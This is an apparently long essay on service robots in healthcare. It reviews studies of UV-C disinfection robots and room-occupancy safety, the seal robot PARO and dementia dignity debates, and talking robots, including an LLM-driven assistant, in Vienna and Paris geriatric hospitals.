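To run LightStrike+, the operator selects the room on a screen and presses a button. The cycle starts once the machine senses that the operator has left. A cone inside the room faces the door and stops the cycle if it detects movement. Another cone outside shows the time remaining and has a control for stopping the light. A sign on the door reads "DO NOT ENTER". The device in *Implementation of an Environmental Cleaning Protocol in Hospital Critical Areas*, an Italian hospital study, also shuts off if somebody opens the door.

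Omnia, a self-driving robot from the Dutch firm Ryberg, has door guards and control tablets, and its lamps come on after a ten-second delay. *Usability and microbial validation study of an autonomous UV-C disinfection robot* (de Jager, Delzenne and Claessen, 2026), co-written by Ryberg staff, describes a laboratory test of the robot. On the first run, the novice operator couldn't start it because the emergency stop was still engaged, which the tablets did not show clearly. The mistake was harmless, but operators shouldn't have to rely on a confusing screen to confirm that a room is empty.

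Most of these sensors detect movement, so they will respond to a nurse coming through the door but may miss a patient who is asleep or unconscious. Somebody therefore has to look around the room first. *Ultraviolet disinfection robots to improve hospital cleaning*, a 2021 commentary, said such robots would ideally detect whether a patient's room is still occupied. The FDA's rules for these devices now include safeguards against running in an occupied room, according to Healthcare Purchasing News' *FDA Classifies Whole-Room Microbial-Reduction Devices as Class II for Enhanced Regulation*.

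### Self-driving robots in Vienna and Barcelona

Füszl, Zatorska and colleagues (2021), in *The use of a UV-C disinfection robot in the routine cleaning process*, tested a self-driving robot in two outpatient waiting areas at Vienna General Hospital in the summer of 2020. The installation team mapped the furniture beforehand and programmed three-minute stops. An operator started the robot remotely after the cleaners had finished and all the doors were closed. A run took 20 to 25 minutes.

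The robot needed many attempts to finish a run by itself because staff had moved furniture slightly during the day, the internet connection dropped, and people walked in. The team had cordoned off the area and put warning signs on the doors, but staff still came through on their way back to their night-shift rooms nearby. Füszl and colleagues rightly call this normal in a hospital. Staff who have used the same route every night will probably assume a cordon is meant for visitors. The robot handled the intrusions safely by switching off, but somebody then had to restart it. The team concluded that it was not ready for routine use.

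*Performance of an Autonomous Sanitary Sterilisation Ultraviolet Machine (ASSUM) on terminal disinfection* (Herrera, Roca and colleagues, 2024) covers a different robot's work at Hospital Clínic in Barcelona over ten months of 2023. The robot worked on weekday afternoons and evenings in six operating theatres and a 14-bed intensive care unit, where it disinfected rooms after patients with resistant bacteria had left. It completed 439 runs, with the light on for about 15 minutes in each.

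A trained technician had to supervise the robot constantly, partly to keep staff away from the ultraviolet light. In the theatres, the robot followed its programmed route automatically in 226 of the 336 runs. In intensive care, the technician drove it by hand in 89 per cent of the 103 runs, because the rooms were small and there was often something in the way.

The plan was to treat every theatre each working day if it was free. Six theatres over roughly 215 weekdays would allow nearly 1,300 runs, so the robot completed about a quarter of the maximum. Herrera and colleagues report that theatres were often still in use during the technician's shift, though they don't count the runs lost for that reason. Skipping an occupied theatre is the right way to yield, but it means the busiest theatres, which may need disinfecting most, are the least likely to be disinfected.

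### How long a bed can wait

The length of a run depends on the machine, the room and the dose. The table includes the studies above, along with a test of the robot Violet in a hospital scanner room, from *Exploring the Applicability of Robot-Assisted UV Disinfection in Radiology*, and the procedure for single rooms from *Impact of a pulsed xenon disinfection system*, a study of 48 hospitals.

| Machine and place | How it moved | Length of a run |
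|---|---|---|
| Vienna, waiting areas | Drove itself | 20–25 minutes |
| Barcelona, theatres and intensive care | Drove itself or under manual control | About 15 minutes |
| Omnia, laboratory | Drove itself | 13, 27 or 40 minutes for about 54 square metres, depending on the dose |
| Violet, scanner room | Under manual control in the test | Under 15 minutes |
| Taiwan, isolation rooms | Placed on each side of the bed | 10 minutes |
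| Xenex lamp, single rooms | Placed in two or three positions | 10–15 minutes |

These times do not include fetching the machine from wherever it was last used, or preparation, which took the Omnia operator another four to seven minutes in most runs.

*Implementation Lessons Learned From the Benefits of Enhanced Terminal Room (BETR) Disinfection* (Anderson, Knelson and colleagues, 2018) is the largest record of how hospitals cope with the delay. Over the 28-month trial, nine US hospitals used ultraviolet devices, almost certainly wheeled lamps, in 16,220 of 18,411 eligible rooms, or 88 per cent. Bed control staff, who assign patients to rooms, put cleaners under time pressure, and nurse managers had negative views of the process. The hospitals tracked how often cleaners used the devices and gave the cleaners feedback, so a hospital without a research team's support might well skip more rooms.

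The delay is small on average. Even if every run had held a room for half an hour, the total would be about 340 bed-days, or little more than one per hospital per month. But each delay still affects the patient who needs a bed at that moment, who may be on a trolley in the emergency department, and the nurse looking after him.

For *Facilitators and barriers for the use of ultraviolet-C disinfection* (2026), Dukes, Hockett Sherlock and colleagues interviewed 34 cleaning and infection-control staff at 22 US Veterans Affairs hospitals. The hospitals used many kinds of device, and the study doesn't separate self-driving ones from those that staff wheel into place. One head of cleaning recalled that nurses "would get mad" about an extra ten minutes per room, but this account is secondhand because the study did not interview ward nurses. One hospital had given up UV-C altogether. Another had stopped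 using it in patients' rooms and used it in operating theatres only after hours.

Managers at the first of these hospitals eased the conflict by assigning cleaners to particular wards. The cleaners and nurses learned each other's routines, so both could plan for the extra time. This probably works better than a faster lamp, because a nurse who knows at noon that a room will be ready at two can tell the waiting patient.

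The machines also affected how colleagues treated the cleaners. At one hospital, infection-control staff used bacterial tests and the devices' usage reports to criticise cleaners, which interviewees called "tattling". Relations improved after the cleaning department took charge of both. Elsewhere, cleaners felt that working with the technology made others see them as professionals.

### Who asks people to leave

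Hospitals mostly use the light after a patient has been discharged or transferred, but the patient may still be in the room waiting for transport, or a family may be packing the belongings of someone who died that morning. None of these studies describes anyone asking a patient or relative to leave, and according to FDA's decision on LightStrike+, the application contained no specific information on patients' perspectives.

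A countdown outside the door can keep people from entering, but a member of staff should ask those inside to leave. Staff can explain the reason, help someone with a walking frame and give a family another half hour. Bed control may want the room sooner, and without an agreed rule, the decision about when to clear it may fall to a cleaner with little authority to refuse. None of the studies took place in a care home, where asking would be even harder because residents would be leaving their own bedrooms.

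Sometimes the room can't be emptied. *Clinical and microbiological effect of pulsed xenon ultraviolet disinfection* describes a Japanese intensive care unit where five of the six beds stood in an open space, separated by curtains. While a wheeled lamp disinfected one bed space, staff put up portable drapes to block its light. A patient on the other side could stay, but would reasonably want to know what the drapes were for.

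Cleaners also have to wait. In Taiwan, Chen and colleagues ran the lamp before the cleaners went in, partly to reduce their exposure to airborne microbes. They also recommend turning movable items towards the lamp before it starts. This improves the dose the items receive, but someone has to enter the contaminated room to do it.

### A pump behind the closed door

A nurse who urgently needs a drip pump from the room can stop the light by opening the door or using the control outside, depending on the machine. The light goes off at once, so the safety rule still holds, but the disinfection cycle is interrupted. None of the studies reports how often staff stopped a cycle to fetch equipment, or whether they then had to start again. Moving the equipment out beforehand would avoid the interruption, but pumps and ventilators are among the things that need disinfecting.

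*Development and Demonstration of a Wireless Ultraviolet Sensing Network for Dose Monitoring* proposes relaxing the empty-room rule. With UV sensors and protective equipment, a trained operator could stay in the room, move furniture that blocks the light and clean during disinfection. This would shorten the wait for the bed. But it would replace a rule everybody can understand with one that depends on correct equipment and procedure. The long-term risk of regular low doses of UV is also uncertain.

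No published study seems to describe whether a disinfection robot waits its turn in a corridor. Xenex, which makes LightStrike+, told an FDA panel that the design of mobile UV devices can make them difficult or dangerous to move through a hospital, but this concerns transport in general rather than who gives way. With its lamps off, a self-driving disinfection robot is another wide machine sharing the corridor with beds. The Barcelona model, which is 90 centimetres long, 60 wide and 150 high, needs the same rules about yielding as a delivery cart.

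### Whether the disruption is worth it

The ultraviolet light cleans surfaces. In Vienna, 32 of 64 samples had low bacterial counts after manual cleaning, and 62 of 64 did after the robot's run. It is harder to show that the light reduces infections. In Barcelona, the surgical infection rate fell from 8.7 to 7.5 per cent, a difference that could easily be chance, and resistant bacteria in intensive care patients' clinical samples did not decrease. An earlier analysis cited by Dukes and colleagues linked UV-C in Veterans Affairs hospitals to 19 per cent fewer bloodstream infections with one group of bacteria. In 2025, the FDA said it had not seen sufficient evidence of an effect on hospital infections.

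Making people wait is easiest to justify when the last patient carried resistant bacteria, because the next patient in the room then has about twice the usual risk of acquiring them. Ten or fifteen minutes seems reasonable for a plausible benefit. The same wait is harder to justify after every discharge while patients are queuing for beds.

### Recorded exposures

There seems to be no published record of a UV disinfection robot, whether self-driving or wheeled into place, injuring anyone in a hospital or care home. Herrera and colleagues report no safety issues in ten months, but a technician was always watching. In Vienna, the incidents in which people walked in and stopped the robot could count as near misses, but Füszl and colleagues report neither how many there were nor any measurement of exposure. Staff at the Veterans Affairs hospitals worried about eye injuries and sunburn, especially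 when the devices were new, but the study contains no confirmed cases.

An accident in another industry shows how an automatic shut-off can fail unnoticed. Kwon, Moon and colleagues (2016), in *Case series of keratitis in poultry abattoir workers*, investigated an outbreak of eye disease at a South Korean abattoir from December 2012 to June 2013. A lamp for disinfecting aprons had not been turning off at its set times, and 26 of the 41 workers had damage to the surface of the eye. A hospital could more easily miss a single case, because a cleaner whose eyes start to hurt at midnight may not connect the pain with a door she opened that afternoon.

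## The seal robot PARO and the dignity of people with dementia

PARO is a robot in the shape of a baby harp seal, used mostly with people with dementia, who hold and stroke it. It can't move from place to place, so it enters a bedroom only when somebody carries it in. The relevant norm is to respect residents' dignity, and the staff who put the seal on a resident's lap are the ones who follow or break it. The designers share some of the responsibility because they made PARO seem alive.

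### How the seal responds and how care homes use it

PARO is 57 centimetres long and weighs 2.55 kilograms, about as much as a small newborn baby. According to the World Economic Forum's *Robots are helping to take care of Japanese senior citizens* (2018), it reacts to touch, speech and light by moving its head, blinking and playing recordings of seal cries. About 5,000 were in use at the time, 3,000 of them in Japan, where one cost 400,000 yen ($3,800). *Increasing efficiency and well-being?*, a review of care devices, says that PARO has a simple model of emotions that lets it display happiness, anger or sleepiness, and can learn to respond to a name. Its gestures and sounds become more affectionate the longer somebody uses it.

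Care homes use PARO partly because many of them don't allow pets. *A Randomized Trial Using PARO with Minimal Caregiver Involvement* (Inoue, Kono and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical group session in Japanese homes. After lunch, a staff member put the seal on the table in the day room and announced, "PARO is here." Four or five residents shared each seal for an hour, and staff stepped in only if someone needed help reaching it or kept it from the others. Staff then announced that it was time to put PARO away and removed it.

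### A trial with the robot switched off

In *Use of a Robotic Seal as a Therapeutic Tool*, Moyle, Jones and colleagues (2017) report a trial with 415 residents with dementia in 28 Australian care homes. They randomly assigned whole homes to each condition, since residents of the same home might otherwise come across each other's seals. Nine homes received PARO, ten received PARO with its robotic features disabled, and nine continued their usual care. The switched-off seal was a good comparison because it has the same fur, weight and face, so any difference between the effects of the two seals comes from the movement and sound.

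A research assistant brought each resident the seal three afternoons a week for ten weeks and left them alone with it for 15 minutes each time. In earlier trials, a person had encouraged residents to interact with the robot, which made it hard to tell whether the robot or the person's company had helped. Researchers filmed the residents and coded their behaviour. The table gives effect sizes as Cohen's d, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation. Moyle and colleagues treat 0.2 as small and 0.6 as medium.

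| Outcome | PARO compared with switched-off PARO | PARO compared with usual care |
|---|---|---|
| Looking at the seal | 0.61 more | Not applicable |
| Positive talk involving the seal | 0.29 more | Not applicable |
| Pleasure | No significant difference | 0.20 more |
| Neutral expression | No significant difference | 0.18 less |
| Agitation on video | No significant difference | 0.12 less |
| Agitation as rated by staff | No significant difference | No significant difference |

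The seal's robotic features clearly held residents' attention, but the trial did not show that they made residents calmer than the switched-off seal did. The switched-off seal did not significantly reduce agitation compared with usual care, so these results do not establish that the two seals are equally soothing. The staff ratings are weak evidence because many staff did not complete the forms.

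Some of the pleasure also came from novelty. PARO's advantage over usual care fell from 0.78 in the first week to 0.60 in the fifth and 0.35 in the tenth. Five weeks after the sessions ended, the benefits had disappeared.

In the first and fifth weeks, residents with PARO showed more anger than those receiving usual care. Videos showed that this anger came from a small group of people. They were angry about things such as PARO interrupting what they were doing, other residents repeatedly handling it, or somebody taking it away, not at the seal itself. Moyle and colleagues accept that this may be an adverse effect of PARO. They conclude that a soft toy may be enough when money is short, and that PARO should not replace staff time, though it may help when staff are busy elsewhere.

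### Newer evidence

The evidence has not become much stronger since then. Kim and Jeon (2026), in *Care Robots as Emerging Health Technologies*, reviewed 34 randomised trials of care robots with adults and children. Four trials, all using PARO, measured agitation in 484 people. The pooled effect was 0.32 in PARO's favour, on a scale similar to Cohen's d, but the 95 per cent confidence interval ran from −0.07 to 0.71, so the true average could be zero. Kim and Jeon rated this evidence as very low certainty. The review's only significant result was for a broader group of dementia symptoms, measured in six trials, and it was no longer significant when they left out any one of five of those trials. The largest effect among the six came from a different robot pet.

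Earlier pooled analyses were more favourable. One, summarised in *From Social Robotics to Ecological Cognitive Care*, found significantly less agitation across 14 studies, but the studies included lifelike baby dolls and humanoid robots as well as PARO.

Inoue and colleagues compared one PARO session a week with three for 85 residents of six group homes over a month. Care workers' reported burden fell significantly more with three sessions, by 3.29 points on a questionnaire. Residents' symptoms also improved more, but this difference could be due to chance (p = 0.068). The pandemic ended the trial early, no group went without PARO, and the care workers who filled in the questionnaire knew how often the sessions took place. PARO's inventor, Takanori Shibata, is a co-author, although he took no part in collecting or analysing the data.

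### A Japanese care home that tried three robots

For his book *Robots Won't Save Japan*, the anthropologist James Wright spent seven months in a Japanese care home he calls Sakura. He watched staff work before, during and after the introduction of the seal robot PARO, the lifting robot Hug and the humanoid Pepper. The home kept none of them. In *Relatives and Robots*, an interview published by AAGE, an association of anthropologists who study ageing, Wright says staff had to move, clean, store and update the robots. Nobody had planned for these tasks, and they took the place of talking with residents. Care workers described closeness to residents as central to their work, but the robots increased the distance between them. In a passage in Asian Robotics Review's *Are Eldercare Robots Ineffective?*, Wright adds that staff had to explain the robots to residents repeatedly and monitor the robots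 constantly during use.

Two residents' reactions to PARO show why somebody had to supervise its use. According to Wright, one kept trying to strip off the seal's fur, and another grew so attached to it that she refused to eat or go to bed without it.

Care workers rejected Hug most firmly, although more than 80 per cent of them had back pain and it would have spared them some lifting. One thought it disrespectful to move a resident "like a piece of luggage". Manuals for lifting devices are unlikely to include this dignity norm, and the staff seem to have put it into words only when the machine arrived, much as the TUG robot had prompted American nurses to talk about manners.

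Wright studied one home, and most of these judgements come from staff. *Can 'Robots Won't Save Japan' Save Robotics?* (2024), a highly favourable review of Wright's book, argues that the book's portrayal of the residents suggests PARO did better than Wright and the care team thought. The challenge is fair, because a resident can enjoy holding a robot that staff find a nuisance to clean, and one who won't go to bed without the seal has at least shown that she values it.

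### The argument that PARO violates dignity

The philosophical objection to robots like PARO contains three separate charges, any of which could be enough to condemn it.

1. PARO comforts residents by making them believe that it is alive and fond of them, and it is wrong to comfort people through a false belief.
2. To give an adult a cuddly toy is to treat her as a child.
3. Care homes and families will give residents a machine in place of human company.

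In *The march of the robot dogs*, Robert Sparrow argues that we have a duty to ourselves to see the world accurately, and that designing robot pets is unethical to the extent that it encourages people to delude themselves. He calls this duty weak, so enough comfort could outweigh it. It is also hard to see how someone with severe dementia could be failing in such a duty. If anyone does wrong, it is the people who design PARO or give it to residents.

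Sharkey and Sharkey (2021) instead object on grounds of harm. They argue that a robot's appearance and behaviour can create an illusion of sentience, which leads people to trust it too much and to use it for the care and companionship of vulnerable people. On this view, a manager can be deceived as well as a resident, and the manager's mistaken belief that the seal is keeping a resident company has worse consequences than the resident's own mistake.

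One reply is that many residents know PARO is a robot. Saki Sakamoto, a 79-year-old resident quoted by the World Economic Forum, said it "really seemed like it was alive", which is how people talk about something they know is not alive. But neither Moyle and colleagues nor Inoue and colleagues report asking participants what they thought the seal was, so the proportion who are deceived is unknown. It is probably higher among people with severe dementia.

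Another reply is that carers already deceive people with dementia to spare them distress. *The use of deception in dementia-care robots* (2023) gives the example of someone who asks for a dead parent and is told that "they'll come tomorrow". The ethics of such lies are also disputed, so they don't show that deception is right, but a home whose staff tell them has little reason to reject PARO solely because it deceives residents. PARO can't lie in words, though a conversational robot could.

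The Moyle trial gives the objection some unexpected support. If movement and sound produce most of the illusion of life, they should be used only if they help residents, and the trial found that they increased engagement without demonstrably making residents calmer. A home that wants something soothing but worries about deception could therefore try a soft toy first. *Effectiveness of digital technologies to engage and support the wellbeing of people* also reports an analysis in which residents with less cognitive impairment and agitation gained more from PARO. If that is right, the people most likely to mistake it for an animal benefit least. However, a Norwegian trial in Kim and Jeon's review found that quality of life improved only among residents with severe dementia, so it remains unsettled which residents benefit most.

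Some people object that PARO treats residents as children, and one reply is that dolls and pets raise the same question. *Evaluating a co-developed pet robot intervention and implementation for residents with dementia* notes that researchers have likened pet robots to doll therapy. The comparison with dolls doesn't help much, because anyone who finds PARO demeaning will probably say the same of a doll. The comparison with pets is better, because people don't think less of a man of 80 for stroking a cat. Affection for something small and furry therefore can't be what makes a resident with PARO look childish. A carer's sing-song voice could do that, and so could a bib or the assumption that the resident will like the seal because everyone else on the corridor does.

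Amanda Sharkey's *Robots and Human Dignity* notes that people use "dignity" in contradictory ways, and turns to the capability approach, which focuses on what a person is actually able to do and be. PARO does fairly well by that standard if it gives a resident something to do and talk about. In *The psychosocial effects of a companion robot*, an earlier randomised trial, residents who spent time with the seal became less lonely than the control group. They also talked to the seal and touched it more than the home's dog, and more of them joined in conversation about the seal than about the dog.

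The third and most serious charge comes from Sparrow and Sparrow (2006), whose *In the hands of machines?* calls it unethical to try to replace genuine social interaction with robot imitations. Families, as well as managers, may do this. The Petrie-Flom Center's *Advanced Care & Aging* (2019) recounts an example from Sherry Turkle's book *Alone Together*, in which a son says that PARO made it much easier to walk out of the door after visiting his mother in her nursing home. He may have visited more often because leaving was less painful, or he may have left earlier.

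The usual reply is that PARO fills time when residents would otherwise have no company. This was probably true in the Moyle trial, where residents were mostly sitting, wandering, lying down or asleep. But researchers brought the seals, and staff numbers didn't depend on the results, so the trial couldn't show what a home short of money would do with seals of its own. Wright's evidence from Sakura is more troubling, because looking after the robots took up time that staff would have spent with residents, so human company declined even without staff cuts. The lower burden scores that Inoue and colleagues reported can also be read in two ways. Care workers who feel less burdened may be more patient with residents, or their burden may have fallen because they spent less time with residents.

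### Three residents

The first of three imaginary residents of the same home believes that the seal is alive. She saves it a piece of fish from lunch and asks whether it has slept. The charge of deception applies fully to her, yet she is happier on the days the seal comes. Her belief does most harm when it makes her feel responsible for the seal or grieve for it. She may lie awake because she thinks nobody has fed it, or see it motionless and think it has died. Wei Qi Koh, a researcher quoted in AusDoc's *'Are we deliberately deceiving patients?'*, says that people have thought robot pets were dead when the batteries ran out.

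Staff don't have to lie to a resident who thinks PARO is alive to bring it to her. They can say "PARO is here," which is true whatever she believes. If she asks whether it is real, they can tell her that it's a robot and that she is welcome to hold it. She may later forget this, and correcting her every time would be cruel, but inventing stories about the seal's mother goes further than her comfort requires. If the belief starts to frighten her, the home should stop using PARO with her, even if she enjoyed it before.

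The second resident, a retired veterinarian, knows exactly what PARO is. He likes to work out where the sensors are and complains that the flippers are wrong. He isn't being deceived, and staff are unlikely to treat him as a child. But using the robot could still be disrespectful if it leaves him with less company, for instance if the nurse who used to ask about his old practice now leaves him with the seal and goes to do her paperwork.

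The third, a former headmaster with advanced dementia, cradles the seal and hums to it. His daughter walks in and is appalled. She may feel that the home has made her father ridiculous, while the staff see a man who is calm for the first time that day. His social dignity, in Xue and colleagues' sense, depends partly on how others see and treat him, so staff can't dismiss his daughter's reaction as her problem. Her view is also evidence of what he would have wanted, because she knows what he was like.

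But it isn't a veto, because he is the one living with the illness and his present enjoyment counts too, even if it would have embarrassed him 20 years ago, when he was a headmaster. The home could let him have the seal in his own room, where other residents' visitors won't see him, and tell his daughter what staff have observed. Her objection would be much stronger if he had said earlier that he never wanted anything like the seal. Trials are unlikely to settle such cases, because participants who cannot consent need a relative's permission to join, and relatives who find the seal degrading presumably refuse.

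### Offering the seal and taking it away

A dignity norm for PARO would first require staff to offer it rather than impose it. In the Moyle trial, research assistants asked for verbal assent at every session, which is also a good rule for ordinary use. They brought the seal to wherever the resident was, and some residents became angry at being interrupted. Staff who know that a woman folds napkins after lunch can wait until she has finished. The wording of the offer matters too. Staff in the Japanese trial said, "Please play with PARO." In English at least, "Would you like to hold him?" sounds less like something said to a small child and is easier to refuse. Saying "it" instead of "him" would be more honest.

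They would also have to accept refusal, even when it is unspoken. Inoue and colleagues asked staff beforehand who disliked animals or plush toys, watched each person's first reaction to PARO, and excluded anyone who showed aversion. That protects people with a settled dislike, but a resident who loved the seal on Monday may push it away on Wednesday, and that should count as a refusal. PARO can't recognise a refusal and move away, so someone has to remove it.

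While residents use PARO, a staff member should be close enough to notice when someone is frightened, when two people want the same seal, or when someone is pulling off its fur. The Moyle trial shows that residents can engage with the seal on their own, so staff are needed mainly to watch for these problems. This supervision uses some of the time that PARO might save. A care worker can probably watch while she writes her notes in the same room, but not while she is bathing somebody down the hall. Kim and Jeon go further and recommend sessions led by trained staff, with the robot as an addition to human care.

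Taking PARO away needs as much thought as offering it. A fixed 15-minute session suits a trial, but in daily use staff can wait until the resident loses interest, or take the seal when she has something else to look forward to. The Japanese sessions took place between lunch and the afternoon snack, which may have made them easier to end. Switching PARO off and leaving it with the resident would avoid a struggle, but if she thinks it is alive, she may then think it has died. PARO also works while charging, so staff can at least prevent the battery from running out while she is holding it.

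A resident who won't go to bed without the seal, like the woman at Sakura, is a harder problem, because a shared robot can't spend every night with her. A home could buy her a soft toy and see whether she accepts it. It should also decide before the first session whether it can afford to keep PARO, because people who have become attached to the seal lose it suddenly when a trial or loan ends.

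## Talking robots in two geriatric hospitals

People expect a talking robot to answer questions and be quiet at the right times, which they don't expect of PARO because it only makes seal noises. In 2014, a robot in Vienna drove around a busy care hospital and spoke to people, but it could not understand speech. A robot tested in Paris in 2023 and 2024 could hold a conversation but stayed in a quiet side room. Neither trial shows how a conversing robot behaves in a crowded waiting area, where the norms of conversation are hardest to follow.

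### A robot in a Vienna lobby

*A Long-Term Autonomous Robot at a Care Hospital* (Hebesberger, Koertner and colleagues, 2017) reports on the first trial of STRANDS, a four-year European project to build a robot that could work for long periods without technicians. The hospital, Haus der Barmherzigkeit, is a permanent home for about 350 people, many of whom have dementia or several severe illnesses.

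The robot was a green cone 1.75 metres high with blinking blue eyes. For 15 days, it patrolled the ground-floor corridors during office hours, checking that certain doors were closed and that the fire extinguisher was in its place. Twice a day it went to a fixed spot in the lobby and asked passers-by whether they would like to interact with it. Those who did could tap through pages about the project on its screen while it read them aloud. It covered 28 kilometres and ran autonomously for about 49 hours, or 39 per cent of the available working time. The figure was low partly because the robot had problems navigating the busy corridors.

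The researchers watched the lobby for 12 hours and counted 226 interactions. They also interviewed ten staff members and received 70 questionnaires from a workforce of about 465. They did not survey residents, because many could not have answered reliably.

People greeted the robot, waved to it, introduced themselves and asked its name. Several became frustrated, and one complained, "I talked so often to you, but you don't give me any answers!" If a robot opens with a spoken question, people naturally reply aloud, and ignoring them is rude whatever the reason. Mutlu had noticed with TUG that a human-like voice raises expectations, and the Vienna robot raised them further by asking a question.

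### Sharing a workplace with it

According to the study's abstract, the robot became part of daily routines but staff were not willing to share their workspace with it. In the survey, however, employees were split on whether they could imagine having a robot in their own department or workplace, with 35 of 66 leaning towards yes and 31 towards no. Only 24 of 65 had gone through the information on the robot's screen, so saying that most staff "used" it would overstate what they did.

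Employees could like the robot and still not want it at work. It was in the lobby and the administration wing, where they could wave at it in passing, rather than in their own departments, and it didn't make anyone's job easier. Three of the ten interviewees feared that robots would take jobs, and seven hoped that people rather than robots would look after them in old age.

Of the 45 staff who answered the question, 25 did not find the robot's behaviour predictable. Interviewees were unsure whether it had detected them and whether it would move aside, and its sudden appearances seemed to frighten people. Most staff found it easy to walk past the robot, but 40 per cent found it difficult when the robot had to get out of their way. People can yield to each other partly because each can see what the other is about to do. For example, a porter who means to stand aside slows down, looks up and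 steps towards the wall.

Hebesberger and colleagues suggest flashing lights or a head that turns in the direction of travel. Either could show where the robot is going, but a resident with a walking frame also needs to know whether it has detected her. The corridors were full of people in wheelchairs and beds, and nobody knows how predictable they found the robot.

### A robot in a quiet room in Paris

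Blavette, Dacunha and colleagues (2025), in *Acceptability and Usability of a Socially Assistive Robot*, tested ARI, a humanoid robot 1.65 metres tall with a touchscreen on its torso. They tested it with 65 patients of a geriatric day hospital and 32 informal caregivers (relatives or friends who came with them). Patients there have several appointments in a day and spend much of it waiting. ARI could welcome them, explain hygiene rules and consultations, give directions and offer entertainment.

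The sessions in *Socially Pertinent Robots in Gerontological Healthcare* (Alameda-Pineda, Addlesee and colleagues, 2024) took place in a separate room, although the abstract puts the robot in the waiting area. The ethics approval kept the robot, ARI, out of the main waiting room so that patients who didn't want to talk to it would not feel unwelcome. Researchers phoned patients beforehand and, on the day, invited them to stand in front of the robot. One researcher helped the participants and another held a tablet that could stop the robot. ARI produced its own replies, but it never had to approach a stranger, and the room was too small to test its navigation.

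The team revised the system twice and tested each version on different people. Each participant had one session, then rated the robot's acceptability out of 30 and its usability out of 100.

| Version | Main changes | Participants | Acceptability | Usability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May–July 2023 | Rules, stored answers and a basic text generator | 14 | 15.4 | 47.9 |
| September–December 2023 | Large language model | 43 | 20.9 | 57.4 |
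| March–May 2024 | Better speech recognition, instructions to the model tailored to the hospital, and a display showing when a conversation starts and ends | 40 | 22.5 | 69.3 |
| Threshold for a marketable product | | | 25.81 | 72 |

The language model was Vicuna-13B, an open model with 13 billion parameters. Acceptability rose significantly with the second version of the system, which introduced the model, but usability did not differ significantly from the first version until the third. The second version's results can't be attributed to the model alone, because Alameda-Pineda and colleagues report that the team adapted the speech recognition at the same time. The first group was also small, and participants gave their ratings aloud to a researcher, which may have made the ratings more favorable.

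*Integrating a Large Language Model Into a Socially Assistive Robot* (Blavette, Dacunha and colleagues, 2025) gives a more direct measure, based on video recordings of 130 exchanges between ARI and 28 of the patients. The researchers coded an exchange as successful if the robot gave a relevant and coherent answer. The success rate rose from 25 per cent with the first version to 74.5 per cent after the language model was added. The share of exchanges in which ARI failed to understand fell from 47 to 17 per cent.

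In the second version, ARI also began stopping mid-sentence, which happened in 15 per cent of exchanges. For example, it told someone that the toilets were "on your left as you come out of". A patient may try to follow an incomplete direction, but will ask somebody else if the robot says "I don't understand".

### Who makes the first move

The Vienna robot invited people to interact with it, while in Paris a researcher invited them. A study in a children's hospital in Tallinn suggests that the Paris arrangement works better. Leoste, Rakić and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-Robot Interaction With a Socially Assistive Robot in Pediatric Health Care*, counted how many people passing through a lobby looked at a robot. When the robot occasionally spoke but had no poster or intern beside it, 3 per cent looked. With a poster explaining the robot, 19 per cent looked, and when an intern stood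 beside it and invited people to try it, 31 per cent looked. The comparison somewhat overstates the effect of the poster and the intern, because children were the most responsive and made up 42 per cent of passages in the first phase but 75 and 66 per cent in the later ones.

A poster is also the politest way to invite people to talk to a robot, because someone who has just had bad news can walk past it without refusing anybody. It is harder to refuse a person-sized robot that has started talking. Some people in Paris declined to interact with ARI when they first saw it, partly because of its size. Everyone who went ahead had signed a consent form, so Alameda-Pineda and colleagues could not test whether the robot would recognise an unwilling person and leave them alone.

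### When a patient comes with a relative

ARI's first version answered every remark, so it interrupted patients and their companions when they talked to each other. The redesigned system tries to work out who is speaking, to whom, and whose request it is. If a wife says "My husband needs the bathroom", the need is his. If a patient asks when his appointment is and his daughter says ten o'clock, the robot doesn't need to answer.

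A robot that has identified who needs help must still choose whom to address. If a wife asks for directions for her husband, a robot that answers only her ignores the man who needs them. The better default is to turn to him and speak so that both can hear. But he may have asked her to do the talking because he finds it hard, and then a robot that insists on addressing him pressures him to answer. A receptionist would look at him first and see whether he answered.

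The Paris team did not evaluate group conversations in the hospital, so nobody knows how often ARI got this right. In *Human-robot conversation with multiple participants in noisy public spaces*, Lala, Muthukumaran and colleagues (2026) describe a more orderly method, which they demonstrated at the 2025 World Expo in Osaka. Their android, ERICA, asks each of two seated people in turn to talk for about a minute, then asks what they thought of each other's remarks. This ensures the quieter person gets a turn. It would suit patients with a long wait, but not a patient who needs directions to the toilet.

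### Waiting for a slow speaker

People often start replying within 200 milliseconds of the end of another person's turn, according to *Developing Conversational Speech Systems for Robots to Detect Speech Biomarkers of Cognition* (2025). They do this by predicting when the speaker will finish. Dementia can make that prediction harder and lead to longer gaps. Many talking machines instead wait for a fixed length of silence before replying. A robot that waits too briefly talks over someone who is searching for a word, while a long wait makes other people wonder whether it has broken down.

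Instead of waiting for a fixed length of silence, a robot can learn from recorded human conversations when a speaker has finished. In *Applying General Turn-taking Models to Conversational Human-Robot Interaction* (2025), a robot that had learned this way replied faster and interrupted less than one with a fixed limit, and the 39 participants preferred it. It may do less well with people whose pauses differ from those in the recordings. *Challenges in Automatic Speech Recognition for Adults with Cognitive Impairment* (2026) recommends waiting longer for speakers with dementia and showing clearly that the system is listening. In that study, two participants with dementia had so much difficulty saying the system's activation word that the researchers left them out of the accuracy analysis.

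ARI also did not listen while it was speaking, so nobody could interrupt it, which bothered at least one caregiver. When exchanges failed, patients often blamed themselves and asked whether they were speaking loudly or fast enough. In a hospital that people visit because they may have dementia, a patient already worried about her memory could easily mistake the robot's failure for her own.

The Paris results probably understate the difficulty. The study excluded people with severe cognitive impairment, and the patients' average score on a standard cognitive test was 25.7 out of 30, within the normal range. Most residents of the Vienna hospital would have found the same conversation much harder.

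### When to stop talking

In Paris, 110 people agreed to take part, but staff called 13 of them to their appointments before they finished. The appointments rightly took priority, and a researcher was there to end the sessions. An unsupervised robot would have to detect that a nurse had called the patient's name.

A robot would also have to notice when someone has had enough of talking. One patient asked, "So if I don't say anything, it will keep asking me things?" Blavette and colleagues count this among the positive reactions, and it may have been one, but a tired patient might also keep answering out of politeness. In Vienna, people walked away once they noticed the robot repeating the same sentences, but residents who cannot move without help could not have done that.

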